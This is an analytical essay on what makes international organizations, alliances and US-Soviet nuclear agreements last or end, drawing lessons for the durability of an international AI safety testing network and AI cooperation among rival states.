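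Organizations with many members were more likely to survive. Between 1968 and 1978, the survivors had an average of 28 members, while the organizations that ended had 8. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that a large membership spreads the risk, because when one country or region is in trouble, the other members still have a reason to continue. Young organizations were more likely to end, especially in a crisis. From 1939 to 1949, 55 percent of organizations less than ten years old ended, twice the rate for all organizations. Over the whole two centuries, security organizations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, which set standards or carry out research.

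The AI testing network is only about two years old and has ten members, both of which count against its survival, but its technical work counts in its favor. Its new name emphasizes measurement and science, which makes it sound more like the kind of body that lasts.

A technical subject does not fully protect an organization, though. The International Copyright Organization had 14 members on four continents and operated in a fairly calm period. It ended in 1971 after a long conflict between rich countries that exported books and poor ones that wanted cheaper access to them. Questions about who may use advanced AI could divide a technical body in a similar way.

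The Bank for International Settlements outlived its original purpose. Seven countries founded it in 1930 to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War, and the reparations ended two years later. In 1944 the conference that created the International Monetary Fund called for the bank's liquidation, partly because it had helped Germany during the Second World War. But its founders had also given it the job of promoting cooperation among central banks, and European central bankers wanted to keep it. It also earned its own income. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found similar financial independence in other survivors, such as the International Bureau of Education, which sold postage stamps to pay for its wartime work. Few AI safety bodies have money of their own, so a government that loses interest can defund them without formally closing them.

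### Staff, and organizations that do little

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) tested whether an organization's design helps it survive. Of the 150 organizations in the sample, 36 had died outright by 2014, 16 had been replaced by a new body, 9 had been absorbed by an existing one, and 89 were still alive.

Clauses that let members withdraw from a treaty, amend it or interpret it loosely made no measurable difference to whether an organization survived. The researchers had expected these clauses to help, and negotiators put a great deal of effort into them so that treaties can adapt to surprises. Wars between members, falling national incomes, competition from other organizations and the spread of democracy also made no measurable difference. The only strong predictor of death was the size of the secretariat. Organizations with more than 50 permanent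 staff had a risk of death between 77 and 90 percent lower than smaller ones, depending on the model. Weaker evidence suggested that majority voting helped organizations that had survived their first decade or so, and that bodies with a single task became more vulnerable as they aged.

Debre and Dijkstra give examples of what an organization's staff can do. After the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more. Officials can also broker compromises between members or, as McCalla argued about NATO, find new tasks when the old ones end.

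The finding has some weaknesses. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the missing numbers were for organizations that had failed. They classed an organization as small if the historical sources gave no sign of a sizable staff, so some failed organizations may count as small only because they left few records. They also made sure that the sample included prominent bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union, which are large and still exist. That was reasonable, since a random draw could have missed them, but it slightly favors the result.

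Members were more likely to replace an organization when their preferences diverged, and less likely when it had strong powers, such as the ability to settle disputes. So disagreement may lead governments to start again with a new organization, while a small staff makes it easier to let the work stop altogether.

These statistics don't show whether the surviving organizations were useful. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) reports that the political scientist Julia Gray found only about half of the international economic organizations she studied to be functioning. The rest were dead or were what Gray calls zombies, which continue to operate without making progress toward their goals. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) adds that Gray found organizations more likely to function when their secretariats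 could attract talented people and make policy independently. She also found that some organizations that seemed doomed recovered when at least one government still cared and the staff were competent.

Most datasets can't detect this kind of decay. A common rule counts an organization as alive until it has gone ten years without a full meeting of its members, has fewer than three members, or has lost its secretariat. Under that rule, a body that kept its secretariat and members but held its last meeting in 2025 would count as alive until 2035. An AI safety body that sat idle for ten years would be effectively defunct, because test methods in the field can become outdated in a year.

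### When large organizations die anyway

Dijkstra and Debre then studied the major organizations that had died. They counted an organization as major if at least half of the world's states belonged to it, it had strong powers over its members, or it had at least 50 staff. Of 153 major organizations, 10 percent had died, compared with 33 percent of the minor ones. None of the eleven that met all three conditions had died.

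These rates are lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39 percent mainly because they leave out organizations that others replaced or absorbed. They also depend on judgments about individual cases. When Dijkstra and Debre checked the records by hand, their count of dead major organizations rose from 16 to 21, which would bring the rate to about 14 percent.

The study sorted the causes of closure into two groups. Sometimes governments still wanted cooperation but thought the organization was bad at providing it. The League of Nations is the best-known example, and its members decided that building the United Nations was worth the cost. In other cases, governments no longer wanted the cooperation itself. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, far above the threshold of 50 that seemed to protect organizations. Its members still closed it and wrote off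 what they had invested, because they thought the need for it was ending.

This second group is the closer parallel to a fading sense of threat, and it suggests that a large staff helps least when governments think the problem is over. Governments may also be wrong to think so. The refugee organization closed with work unfinished, and its successor, the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, soon took on practical tasks its founders had not intended.

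In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) examined what 26 major terminated organizations left behind, this time including those that others had replaced or absorbed. They scored each organization from 0 to 3 on the continuity of its functions, structure and legal provisions, and again from 0 to 3 on the continuity of its property, staff and other assets. Nine passed on everything, twelve passed on some of it, and five left nothing.

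The League's headquarters in Geneva went to the United Nations, along with about 200 officials. When the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome closed, the UN's new Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) got its library and archives. The FAO later moved from Washington to Rome, although two-thirds of its staff refused to go. The European Union took over two agencies of the Western European Union, a defense organization, but not its staff.

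The figure of 21 out of 26 is less reassuring than it sounds, because it includes organizations that governments ended so that a better one could replace them, and it counts cases where the successor inherited very little. The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which dealt with computing, lost its place in a rapidly changing field to UNESCO, the UN cultural agency. UNESCO took over its functions, but the only assets it accepted were some boxes of archives.

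The other five matter more for AI. They included the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization. Dijkstra and colleagues observe that in these cases falling demand often coincided with the weakening of a dominant state. Successors appear because governments still want the work done. If governments stop wanting AI safety tests, there may be no successor to take over the methods and staff, however good they are.

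### When members leave

Organizations can also lose members one at a time, and governments announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organizations between 1913 and 2022. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) compared withdrawals and deaths across 532 organizations and found that a withdrawal generally did not make death more likely, although observers often take a prominent exit as a sign that the end is near.

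The state that leaves an international organization is often the one that disagrees with the others, so its departure may make the rest more united. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, for example, support for European integration grew in other member states. The League of Nations, which fell from 58 members to 23 before it closed, is not a typical case.

An organization's survival does depend on who leaves. The departure of founding members raised the risk that an organization would die, probably because it lost leadership and legitimacy. Surprisingly, the departure of economically powerful members was associated with survival. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a powerful state's exit may prompt reforms, or that the state may later rejoin. Another possibility is that when powerful states leave as a public gesture, they mostly leave organizations strong enough to survive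 it.

The results are less clear on whether several departures are worse than one. In an earlier working paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that an organization's risk of dying rose as a larger share of its members left. In the published version, they found no strong link. The published analysis deserves more weight, but the change shows how much such results can depend on the data and the model.

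The United States is both a founding member of the testing network and the world's largest economy, so these findings support opposite predictions about an American exit. They may not apply at all, because most of the companies whose models the network exists to test are American. Members of a trade organization can keep trading after one large member leaves, but a testing network would have much less to do without access to the leading models.

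### Does design cause survival?

In all these studies, governments chose how to design their arrangements, and that choice may be related to how long the arrangements would have lasted anyway. States that already trust each other may find it easier to agree on a broad treaty or a large secretariat. If their cooperation then lasts, the cause may be that trust rather than the treaty or secretariat.

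An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 arrangements, half between friendly states and half between wary ones. The friendly arrangements have an 80 percent chance of lasting twenty years and the wary ones 40 percent, whatever institutions they build. Forty of the 50 friendly arrangements build a strong institution, but only 10 of the 50 wary ones do.

| | Friendly | Wary | Number lasting 20 years |
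|---|---|---|---|
| Strong institution | 40 | 10 | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Weak institution | 10 | 40 | 24 of 50 (48%) |

In this constructed example, strong institutions appear to raise the chance of survival by 24 percentage points, even though the example assumes they have no effect. The difference would disappear if researchers could measure friendliness and compare only equally friendly groups. In practice they have only rough measures, such as how similarly countries vote at the United Nations, so some of the bias probably remains.

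The bias can also make military coordination look less effective than it is. Leeds and Savun point out that allies may insist on close coordination when they are most worried about betrayal, which might explain why these alliances ended in violation more often. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge a similar problem with secretariats, since powerful states may give a large staff to the organizations they most want to keep. They report a correlation and leave the question of cause to further research.

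In defense, Leeds and Savun argue that leaders presumably choose a treaty's terms because they expect them to work, and that it would be odd for governments to spend so much effort on clauses that made no difference. This is a fair reason to doubt that the whole effect is an illusion, but it doesn't help us estimate how much is real. Debre and Dijkstra's results weaken the argument somewhat, because negotiators also work hard on flexibility clauses, and those had no visible effect on survival.

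The problem is especially serious for AI because countries that already cooperate closely are likely to build the strongest institutions first. If a well-staffed body run by Britain, Japan and Canada lasted twenty years, that would be weak evidence that the same design could keep the United States and China cooperating. An arrangement between those two rivals that survived a period of low concern would be stronger evidence, even if it did much less.

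## NATO, and the alliances that dissolved

Leeds and Savun left NATO out of their statistics, but it is the best-known alliance to have outlived its enemy. Twelve states founded it in 1949, mainly from fear of the Soviet Union, though their treaty does not name an adversary. At first they set up little more than a council and a defense committee. Duffield explains that this changed in 1950, when the Korean War made a Soviet attack on Europe look much more likely. The members then created a permanent headquarters, an international staff and an integrated command, where officers from many countries plan and run operations together. Scholars later credited these institutions with saving NATO, but governments built them when their fear of a Soviet attack was high.

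When the Cold War ended, two American political scientists expected NATO to fade. John Mearsheimer argued in 1990 that the Soviet threat held the alliance together, and that without it the United States would probably leave Europe. Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1993 that NATO might survive for a while but would not last many years.

### What NATO did without an enemy

NATO grew instead. It had 16 members in 1990 and has 32 now, including nearly all the Soviet Union's former allies in Eastern Europe.

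NATO also started to fight, which it had never done during the Cold War. War broke out in Bosnia in 1992, and neither European diplomacy nor United Nations peacekeepers could stop it. NATO first saw combat in 1994, when its aircraft shot down four Bosnian Serb jets. It bombed Bosnian Serb forces the next year and then led a peacekeeping force of about 60,000 troops. In 1999 it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo, although, as in Bosnia, nobody had attacked a NATO member.

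After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the allies invoked Article 5, their promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, for the first time. But the United States began the war in Afghanistan largely outside NATO's command. In 2003 NATO took over the international security force there, which had about 130,000 troops at its peak, most of them American. The allies left in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power, so an alliance can stay active for years without achieving much.

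Meanwhile, NATO became less able to do its original job of defending its members. The United States cut its forces in Europe from more than 300,000 troops to fewer than 80,000. European members' military spending fell from about 3 percent of GDP in the late 1980s to about 1.5 percent in 2014. Mearsheimer and Waltz were wrong about the organization but closer to right about its members' willingness to pay for one another's defense.

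That willingness came back with the threat. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. NATO stationed multinational forces in Poland and the Baltic states, its European members raised their military budgets, and Finland and Sweden joined. The allies already had a working command structure to build on.

People disagree about whether NATO's members were wise to keep the alliance. Mearsheimer and others argue that its expansion provoked Russia. If so, the alliance's survival helped to revive its enemy. Critics reply that Russia attacked countries outside NATO and reacted mildly when Finland joined. AI cooperation has no close equivalent of this problem, because governments would not make an uncontrolled AI system more hostile by keeping a testing network going.

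### Why it survived

One explanation is that the threat never fully went away. Duffield points out that Russia kept the strongest military and by far the largest nuclear arsenal in Europe, and that nobody could be sure of its intentions. This explains well why Poland wanted to join, but it is less convincing for Western Europe, where governments that truly feared Russia would hardly have halved their military effort. They may have valued membership as protection against an unlikely threat because it demanded little of them.

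New dangers also gave NATO something to do, but governments could have dealt with them in other ways, and in Bosnia they tried to. They turned to NATO because it could run an air campaign and then command a large force on the ground. Duffield therefore thinks that NATO's reusable assets, which Wallander emphasized, mattered only in combination with new threats, and that neither alone would have been reason enough to keep the alliance. That seems right, though we can't test what would have happened without the Bosnian war. Duffield also warns that scholars developed some of their theories of persistence with NATO in mind, so its survival can't count as independent support for those theories.

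Duffield gives much less credit to NATO's officials. By 2012 the organization had more than 5,000 civilian employees, about 1,200 of them on the international staff in Brussels. McCalla's theory implies that they would fight for their jobs, but Duffield finds little evidence that they influenced what governments did. Secretaries general sometimes helped members to cooperate, but the main decisions about NATO's future matched what governments already wanted. NATO fits Debre and Dijkstra's finding that organizations with large staffs survive, but its staff do not seem to have saved it, which is a reason for caution about that finding.

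NATO may also have survived partly because it reassured its members about a reunited Germany, and German leaders themselves valued the alliance for that reason. Wolford, in *American Alliances and the Long Peace*, adds that American protection allowed Germany and Japan to spend less on weapons, which made it easier for their former enemies to trust them. This reassurance did not depend on the Soviet Union, but it is hard to say how much it helped NATO survive, because the European Union was increasingly providing it too.

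Finally, the United States wanted NATO to continue. Waltz admitted in 2000 that he had expected it to dwindle, and argued that it had survived because Washington found it useful for keeping influence over Europe. *Conflicting Visions* (Byrne, 2013) reports that some realists think, more generally, that alliances last longer when one member is strong enough to lead. Wolford notes that America's alliances with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines have also lasted for decades, although those countries still had reason to fear China and North Korea.

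The political scientist Wallace Thies offers a different explanation in *Why NATO Endures* (2009). He argues that NATO is unlike older alliances because nearly all its members are democracies, which do not fear one another. Elections also help, since an ally that dislikes an American president can wait for the next one. Thies adds that no responsible leader wants to be blamed for wrecking NATO.

### Five arrangements that ended

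| Arrangement | Period | What changed | What outlasted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact | 1955–1991 | Communist governments fell and Moscow stopped propping them up | No successor |
| SEATO (Southeast Asia) | 1954–1977 | The United States left Vietnam and made up with China | The treaty itself |
| CENTO (Middle East) | 1955–1979 | Revolutions in Iraq and then Iran | Some transport and telephone links |
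| Western European Union | 1954–2011 | The European Union took over its work | Its tasks and two agencies |
| CoCom (export controls) | 1949–1994 | The Soviet bloc collapsed | Its lists of controlled goods |

The Warsaw Pact had a joint command, common weapons and decades of shared planning. NATO, its official enemy, still existed when the members dissolved the pact in July 1991, several months before the Soviet Union broke up. But the pact lacked willing members. Its largest joint operation was the 1968 invasion of one of them, Czechoslovakia. Once Moscow was no longer willing to use force to control its allies, they left, and all of them later entered NATO, East Germany by uniting with West Germany. They had come to see Moscow as a greater threat than NATO, which Walt's theory can explain better than a theory about institutional assets.

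SEATO never had forces or a joint command of its own. Only two of its eight members, Thailand and the Philippines, were in Southeast Asia, and the members did not all worry about the same enemy. Pakistan, which was mainly concerned about India, left in the early 1970s after its allies failed to help it in a war with India. The organization closed in 1977, but the members never cancelled the treaty, and the United States still cites it as a basis for its promise to defend Thailand.

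Perceived threats can change when a government does, as Leeds and Savun's result on changes in political institutions would suggest. One example is CENTO, which began as the Baghdad Pact, an alliance of Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Pakistan and Britain meant to contain the Soviet Union. The United States sat on its committees but was not formally a member. Iraq left in 1959, after a revolution had overthrown its king, and Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left in 1979, after the Iranian revolution. The timing seems to contradict the threat account, because the Soviet danger had not receded. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, which borders both Iran and Pakistan. But Iran's new rulers saw the United States as their main enemy.

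The Western European Union (WEU) faced the same new dangers as NATO in the 1990s. Duffield notes that its forerunner, founded in 1948, at first had a more elaborate military organization than NATO. The members handed that structure over to NATO in the early 1950s and kept little besides a promise to defend one another. When Yugoslavia fell apart, European governments gave the WEU some small missions, such as helping to police the Bosnian city of Mostar, but they needed NATO for serious fighting. The European Union then took over the WEU's peacekeeping role and added a mutual-defense clause of its own. This supports Duffield's view, since new threats did little to help an organization that had no means of dealing with them.

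### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is closer to AI policy than the others because it dealt with technology. Its 17 members were most of the NATO countries plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced industrial goods that communist countries might put to military use. If a company wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items to a communist country, its government had to ask the other members, any of which could refuse.

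This arrangement had no treaty behind it and only a small staff in Paris. Members often quarreled over what belonged on the lists, and having a shared enemy did not stop some companies from cheating. In the early 1980s, a tense point in the Cold War, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make submarine propellers quieter.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments wanted Russia to become a prosperous market economy, and their companies wanted its business. CoCom's members closed it in March 1994 before agreeing on a replacement, though they kept applying its export control lists at home. In 1996 they and other countries, including Russia, started its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

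The new arrangement drew its lists of sensitive goods largely from CoCom's, but it dropped the veto. Each government decides its own exports. A government that approves a sale another member recently refused has to notify the others, but it can still go ahead. Keeping the lists but not the veto fits the two-state model, since members lose little by sharing lists and a lot by giving up sales.

Admitting Russia, the old adversary, also meant that it could obstruct updates to the lists after it invaded Ukraine, because members change them by consensus. In 2024 the United States and several allies introduced matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement. An AI agreement would face a similar choice. It could cover far more of the hazard if it included China, but China could then block new rules. Without China, the members could agree more easily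 but would have no say over some of the most capable laboratories.

### NATO in late 2026

Few NATO governments now doubt that Russia is dangerous, but they disagree about how to respond. On November 20, 2026, three cruise missiles fell in southeastern Poland. Polish prosecutors said a factory in Dubna, Russia, had made them, according to ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones* (2026). Russia rejected Poland's accusations. When NATO's foreign ministers met on December 2, Poland asked them to consider shooting down Russian missiles and drones over Ukraine, before they could reach NATO territory. Estonia wanted clear red lines and Finland was open to the idea, but Germany stressed that NATO is defensive and was reluctant to encourage strikes outside NATO territory. AsiaOne's *Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns* (2026) reports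 that NATO would take no collective action because its members had no consensus.

The American position was further from Poland's. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that any country may defend itself, but that he was most concerned that an incident might draw more countries into the war. Semblen's *Rubio attends NATO foreign ministers' meeting in Brussels* (2026), a digest of news coverage, cites reports that his opening remarks, unlike those of other ministers, did not name Russia. Poland sees the shared threat as an external adversary, while Rubio described something closer to a common hazard, a war that could spread through the allies' actions as well as Russia's.

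According to Byrne's summary, Glenn Snyder wrote that every ally fears both that its partners will abandon it and that they will drag it into a fight it has no interest in. Poland has more reason to worry about being abandoned, and the United States about being dragged into a fight. A growing threat can make both fears worse, so it does not necessarily bring allies together.

American policy had already strained the alliance. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, Spain refused to let American forces use its airspace or the bases the two countries share, Italy raised legal objections, and Britain hesitated before allowing the use of its bases. Rubio responded by questioning NATO's relevance, according to *Rubio ratchets up pressure on NATO at key summit* (Noury, 2026). In June, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the refusals "shameful" and announced a six-month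 review of American forces in Europe.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* reports that the administration announced the removal of about 5,000 troops from Germany and cancelled the deployment there of a unit with long-range missiles. Press reports said it might also cut the fighter jets it assigns to NATO by a third and the strategic bombers by half. The review was still unfinished by December, and Rubio said it was meant to modernize NATO, not weaken it.

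European members are spending much more on defense. All have reached the old target of 2 percent of GDP, and Germany plans to reach 3.5 percent by 2029. But they still depend on the United States for satellites, early-warning aircraft and much of their missile defense, and replacing these will take years. Spending more has also not guaranteed American protection. Poland and the Baltic states were the first to meet NATO's new target of 5 percent, and had believed this would secure lasting American support. Apps (2026) reported in *Quiet U.S. pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries* that several hundred American troops had quietly left Estonia, with no clear date for their return.

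Thies would advise against reading too much into this. He observed that people had said NATO was in crisis almost every year, and almost all the warnings proved false. At their July 2026 summit in Ankara, the allies again called their commitment to mutual defense "ironclad". But this time troops have left, and one of his reasons for confidence looks weaker. He assumed that leaders would fear being blamed for damaging NATO, and an American administration that publicly questions the alliance's value seems less worried about that.

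### Threat or institutions?

Neither account explains all of this. The threat account explains military effort well, since it fell by about half after the Cold War and rose again when Russia attacked its neighbors. It is bad at explaining why CENTO collapsed just as the Soviet danger was growing, or why the United States in 2026 is reducing its role in Europe while Russian missiles are landing in Poland. Its defenders can reply that Russia threatens Poland much more than it threatens the United States, and that Washington worries more about China. That is a good reply, but it means a danger holds an alliance together only if the important members rank it about equally high.

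The institutional account explains why governments gave the Bosnian mission to NATO and why CoCom's lists are still in use. But the Warsaw Pact had a joint command too, and its members dissolved it once they were free to choose. NATO's assets are also less secure than they looked in the 1990s, because many of the most valuable ones belong to the United States, which can withdraw them. The AI testing network similarly depends on American companies' models.

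## US-Soviet nuclear agreements after the Cuban Missile Crisis

The nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer parallel to AI safety cooperation than any alliance, because the two countries were adversaries cooperating against a shared danger that their own weapons had created. Each feared an attack by the other, but both also feared that an accident, a false alarm or a misread message might start a war neither wanted.

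In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to write to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, notes that Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. Proposals for a direct link had been made since 1958 without producing an agreement. The United States proposed one again in December 1962, and to Washington's surprise the Soviet Union accepted the following April. The hotline, a pair of teletype machines, began operating on August 30, 1963.

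Fallout from nuclear tests had worried the public since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered no more than three. In July 1963 the negotiators set underground tests aside and, in less than two weeks, agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

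### From the hotline to SALT

It is harder to say how much these agreements helped bring about later ones. The Option Space, a newsletter that has looked for lessons for AI in past disasters, calls them scaffolding for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), but only in passing. The NPT's preamble does refer to the test ban. But by then the superpowers had another motive, because China had tested a bomb in 1964 and Moscow wanted to make sure West Germany never got one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of the bomb. If so, the earlier agreements made the treaty easier to negotiate but were not the main reason for it.

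The evidence is better for SALT, though the influence ran both ways. In 1972 the talks produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles, and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. During the talks, a special working group from the two SALT delegations negotiated the hotline's first upgrade, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement… To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*. The upgrade added satellites to the link. Miller writes that the delegations also negotiated an agreement on accidents, which specified some situations for using the hotline.

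The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the same 1972 summit as the first SALT agreements. It was a response more to encounters between their navies than to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Their ships and aircraft had harassed one another for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement forbids mock attacks and requires the two navies to meet every year to review complaints.

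The Incidents at Sea agreement faced a hard test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around one American ship in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets might then say the United States had broken the agreement, and that the meeting was the place to complain about violations. The Americans went, but declined the usual lavish entertainment. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary said that the Soviets had stopped some kinds of harassment after American complaints, and that American pilots had changed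 how they approached Soviet bombers.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance that the Senate would ratify SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Both governments still largely kept to its limits until 1986, so this is not a clear case of an easily maintained communication channel outlasting a more demanding limit on weapons.

### What happened when the fear fell

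When the Cold War ended, fear of nuclear war fell sharply, and cooperation grew. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which made deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons and allowed on-site inspections. Cooperation probably grew because hostility had fallen along with the fear, making it easier for the governments to trust each other. The 1990s are therefore a poor guide to AI, where officials could stop worrying about accidents while the United States and China remain as suspicious of each other as before.

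As the Soviet Union collapsed, people also began to fear that someone might steal or sell its weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling them. Their program helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. By 2012 Russia could afford its own security and disliked giving Americans access to sensitive sites. It let the main agreement lapse in 2013, and after seizing Crimea it ended most of the remaining work. The program continues in other countries.

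The hotline lasted, but it got less attention. DW's *Ukraine war* says it began to seem superfluous after 1991, and Miller writes that crisis communication became a lower priority as nuclear fears declined. The two governments still added email to it in 2008. But in 1991 the defense scholar Desmond Ball had warned that the link would not survive a nuclear exchange, when leaders would need it to stop the war, and had said that an improved one would cost almost nothing.

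The main limits ended one at a time. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defenses against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and President George W. Bush argued that Russia was no longer an enemy. This is the closest example of a limit ending because a threat had faded. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which had eliminated a class of land-based missiles, ended in 2019 for nearly the opposite reason. The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and American officials also pointed out that China, which had never joined the treaty, had many such missiles.

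### The end of New START

New START took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The treaty was to last ten years, with one possible five-year extension, which the two presidents agreed to in 2021. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation because of American support for Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that Russia stopped sharing data and notifications and the United States did the same. The report also says that American officials saw no large-scale Russian breach of the limits, though they thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024.

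In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. The United States did not reply, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. President Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and Russia agree to restart military communications*. The day after New START expired, an American official told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026," RFE/RL reported. Russia then said it would observe the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Wolf's *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* (2026).

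By late September, the Kremlin had complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday," according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On November 19, Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks.

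*New START* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when the treaty expired, the United Nations warned that the risk of nuclear use was at its highest in decades, so a lack of fear can't explain why it lapsed. Fear had brought the United States and the Soviet Union together in 1963, but sixty years later Russia refused to separate arms control from the dispute over Ukraine, and the United States wanted China included. China refuses to join such negotiations because its arsenal is much smaller. The United States also has less capacity to negotiate and implement a new treaty after recent cuts at the State Department and other agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

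### Do cheap channels outlast costly limits?

The agreements differ in what they cost, what they forbid and how a party can leave.

| Agreement | Running cost | Military sacrifice | Verification | Exit clause | US Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963– | Very low | None | Test messages | None | None needed |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963– | Low | Small, as underground tests could continue | Each side's own detectors | Three months' notice | 80–19 |
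| NPT, 1968– | Moderate | Small for nuclear powers, large for others | International inspectors in non-nuclear states | Three months' notice | 83–15 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972– | Low | Very small | Complaints at yearly meetings | Six months' notice | None needed |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | Low | Large | Satellites and other remote monitoring | Six months' notice | 88–2 |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | High until inspections ended in 2001 | Large | On-site inspections, then remote monitoring | Six months' notice | 93–5 |
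| Nunn-Lugar in Russia, 1991–2014 | Several hundred million dollars a year | None for the US; access to secret sites for Russia | American visits and audits | Lapsed unless both sides renewed it | 86–8 |
| New START, 2010–2026 | Moderate | Moderate | Inspections, data exchange and satellites | Three months' notice, and a fixed end date | 71–26 |

The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement, both channels for communication, have outlived the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START, which limited weapons. But the test ban is also a limit, and it has lasted as long as the hotline. This suggests that an agreement's survival depends on how much its parties have to give up, whether it is a channel or a limit. The NPT fits this pattern for the nuclear powers, which give up little under it, but other countries have accepted a very large restriction under it for more than fifty years, partly because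 many of them rely on American protection.

Military sacrifice seems to matter much more than money, since even Nunn-Lugar cost little next to defense budgets. The sacrifice can also grow over time. In 1972 neither side had a missile defense that worked well, so giving it up was easy. By 2001 the United States thought it could build one and had new reasons to want it. China's missiles likewise made the INF Treaty and New START a greater military sacrifice for the United States. In the two-state model's terms, the temptation to leave rose, and it may also rise with AI.

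The other columns explain less about which agreements survived. Most of the exit clauses are nearly the same, so they can't explain why the test ban outlasted the ABM Treaty. New START's fixed end date did matter, because the treaty could end without anyone withdrawing, whereas Incidents at Sea renews automatically every three years unless a party objects. Domestic support at the start didn't predict survival either. The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties by the widest margins, but decades later presidents withdrew from both without asking it again. Verification from outside has one clear advantage, because a rival can bar inspectors but can't easily disable another country's seismometers and satellites.

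There is also good evidence against the hypothesis. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years, far longer than the average alliance in Leeds and Savun's data. And between 2023 and 2026, New START's limits more or less held even after its data exchanges, which took little effort, had stopped. Breaking the limits would have brought little immediate benefit, since both countries had planned their forces around them and loading extra warheads takes months. Withholding data was an easy way for Russia to show its anger, because a channel that takes little effort to maintain is also easy to suspend in protest.

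Eight well-known agreements are also too few for a real test, and a communication channel's long life makes it look more successful than it is. The parties have little reason to cancel a hotline they aren't using, whereas an arms limit restrains them every day.

### Channels in a crisis

The hotline's record in emergencies is mixed. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when the superpowers backed opposite sides, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages on it. The United States used it to explain its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding… Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (2021). Miller points out that neither side had used it in the tense weeks before the war, and that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, later used it to threaten military action. President Johnson responded by sending ships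 closer to Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, used the line to press Moscow over the war between India and Pakistan.

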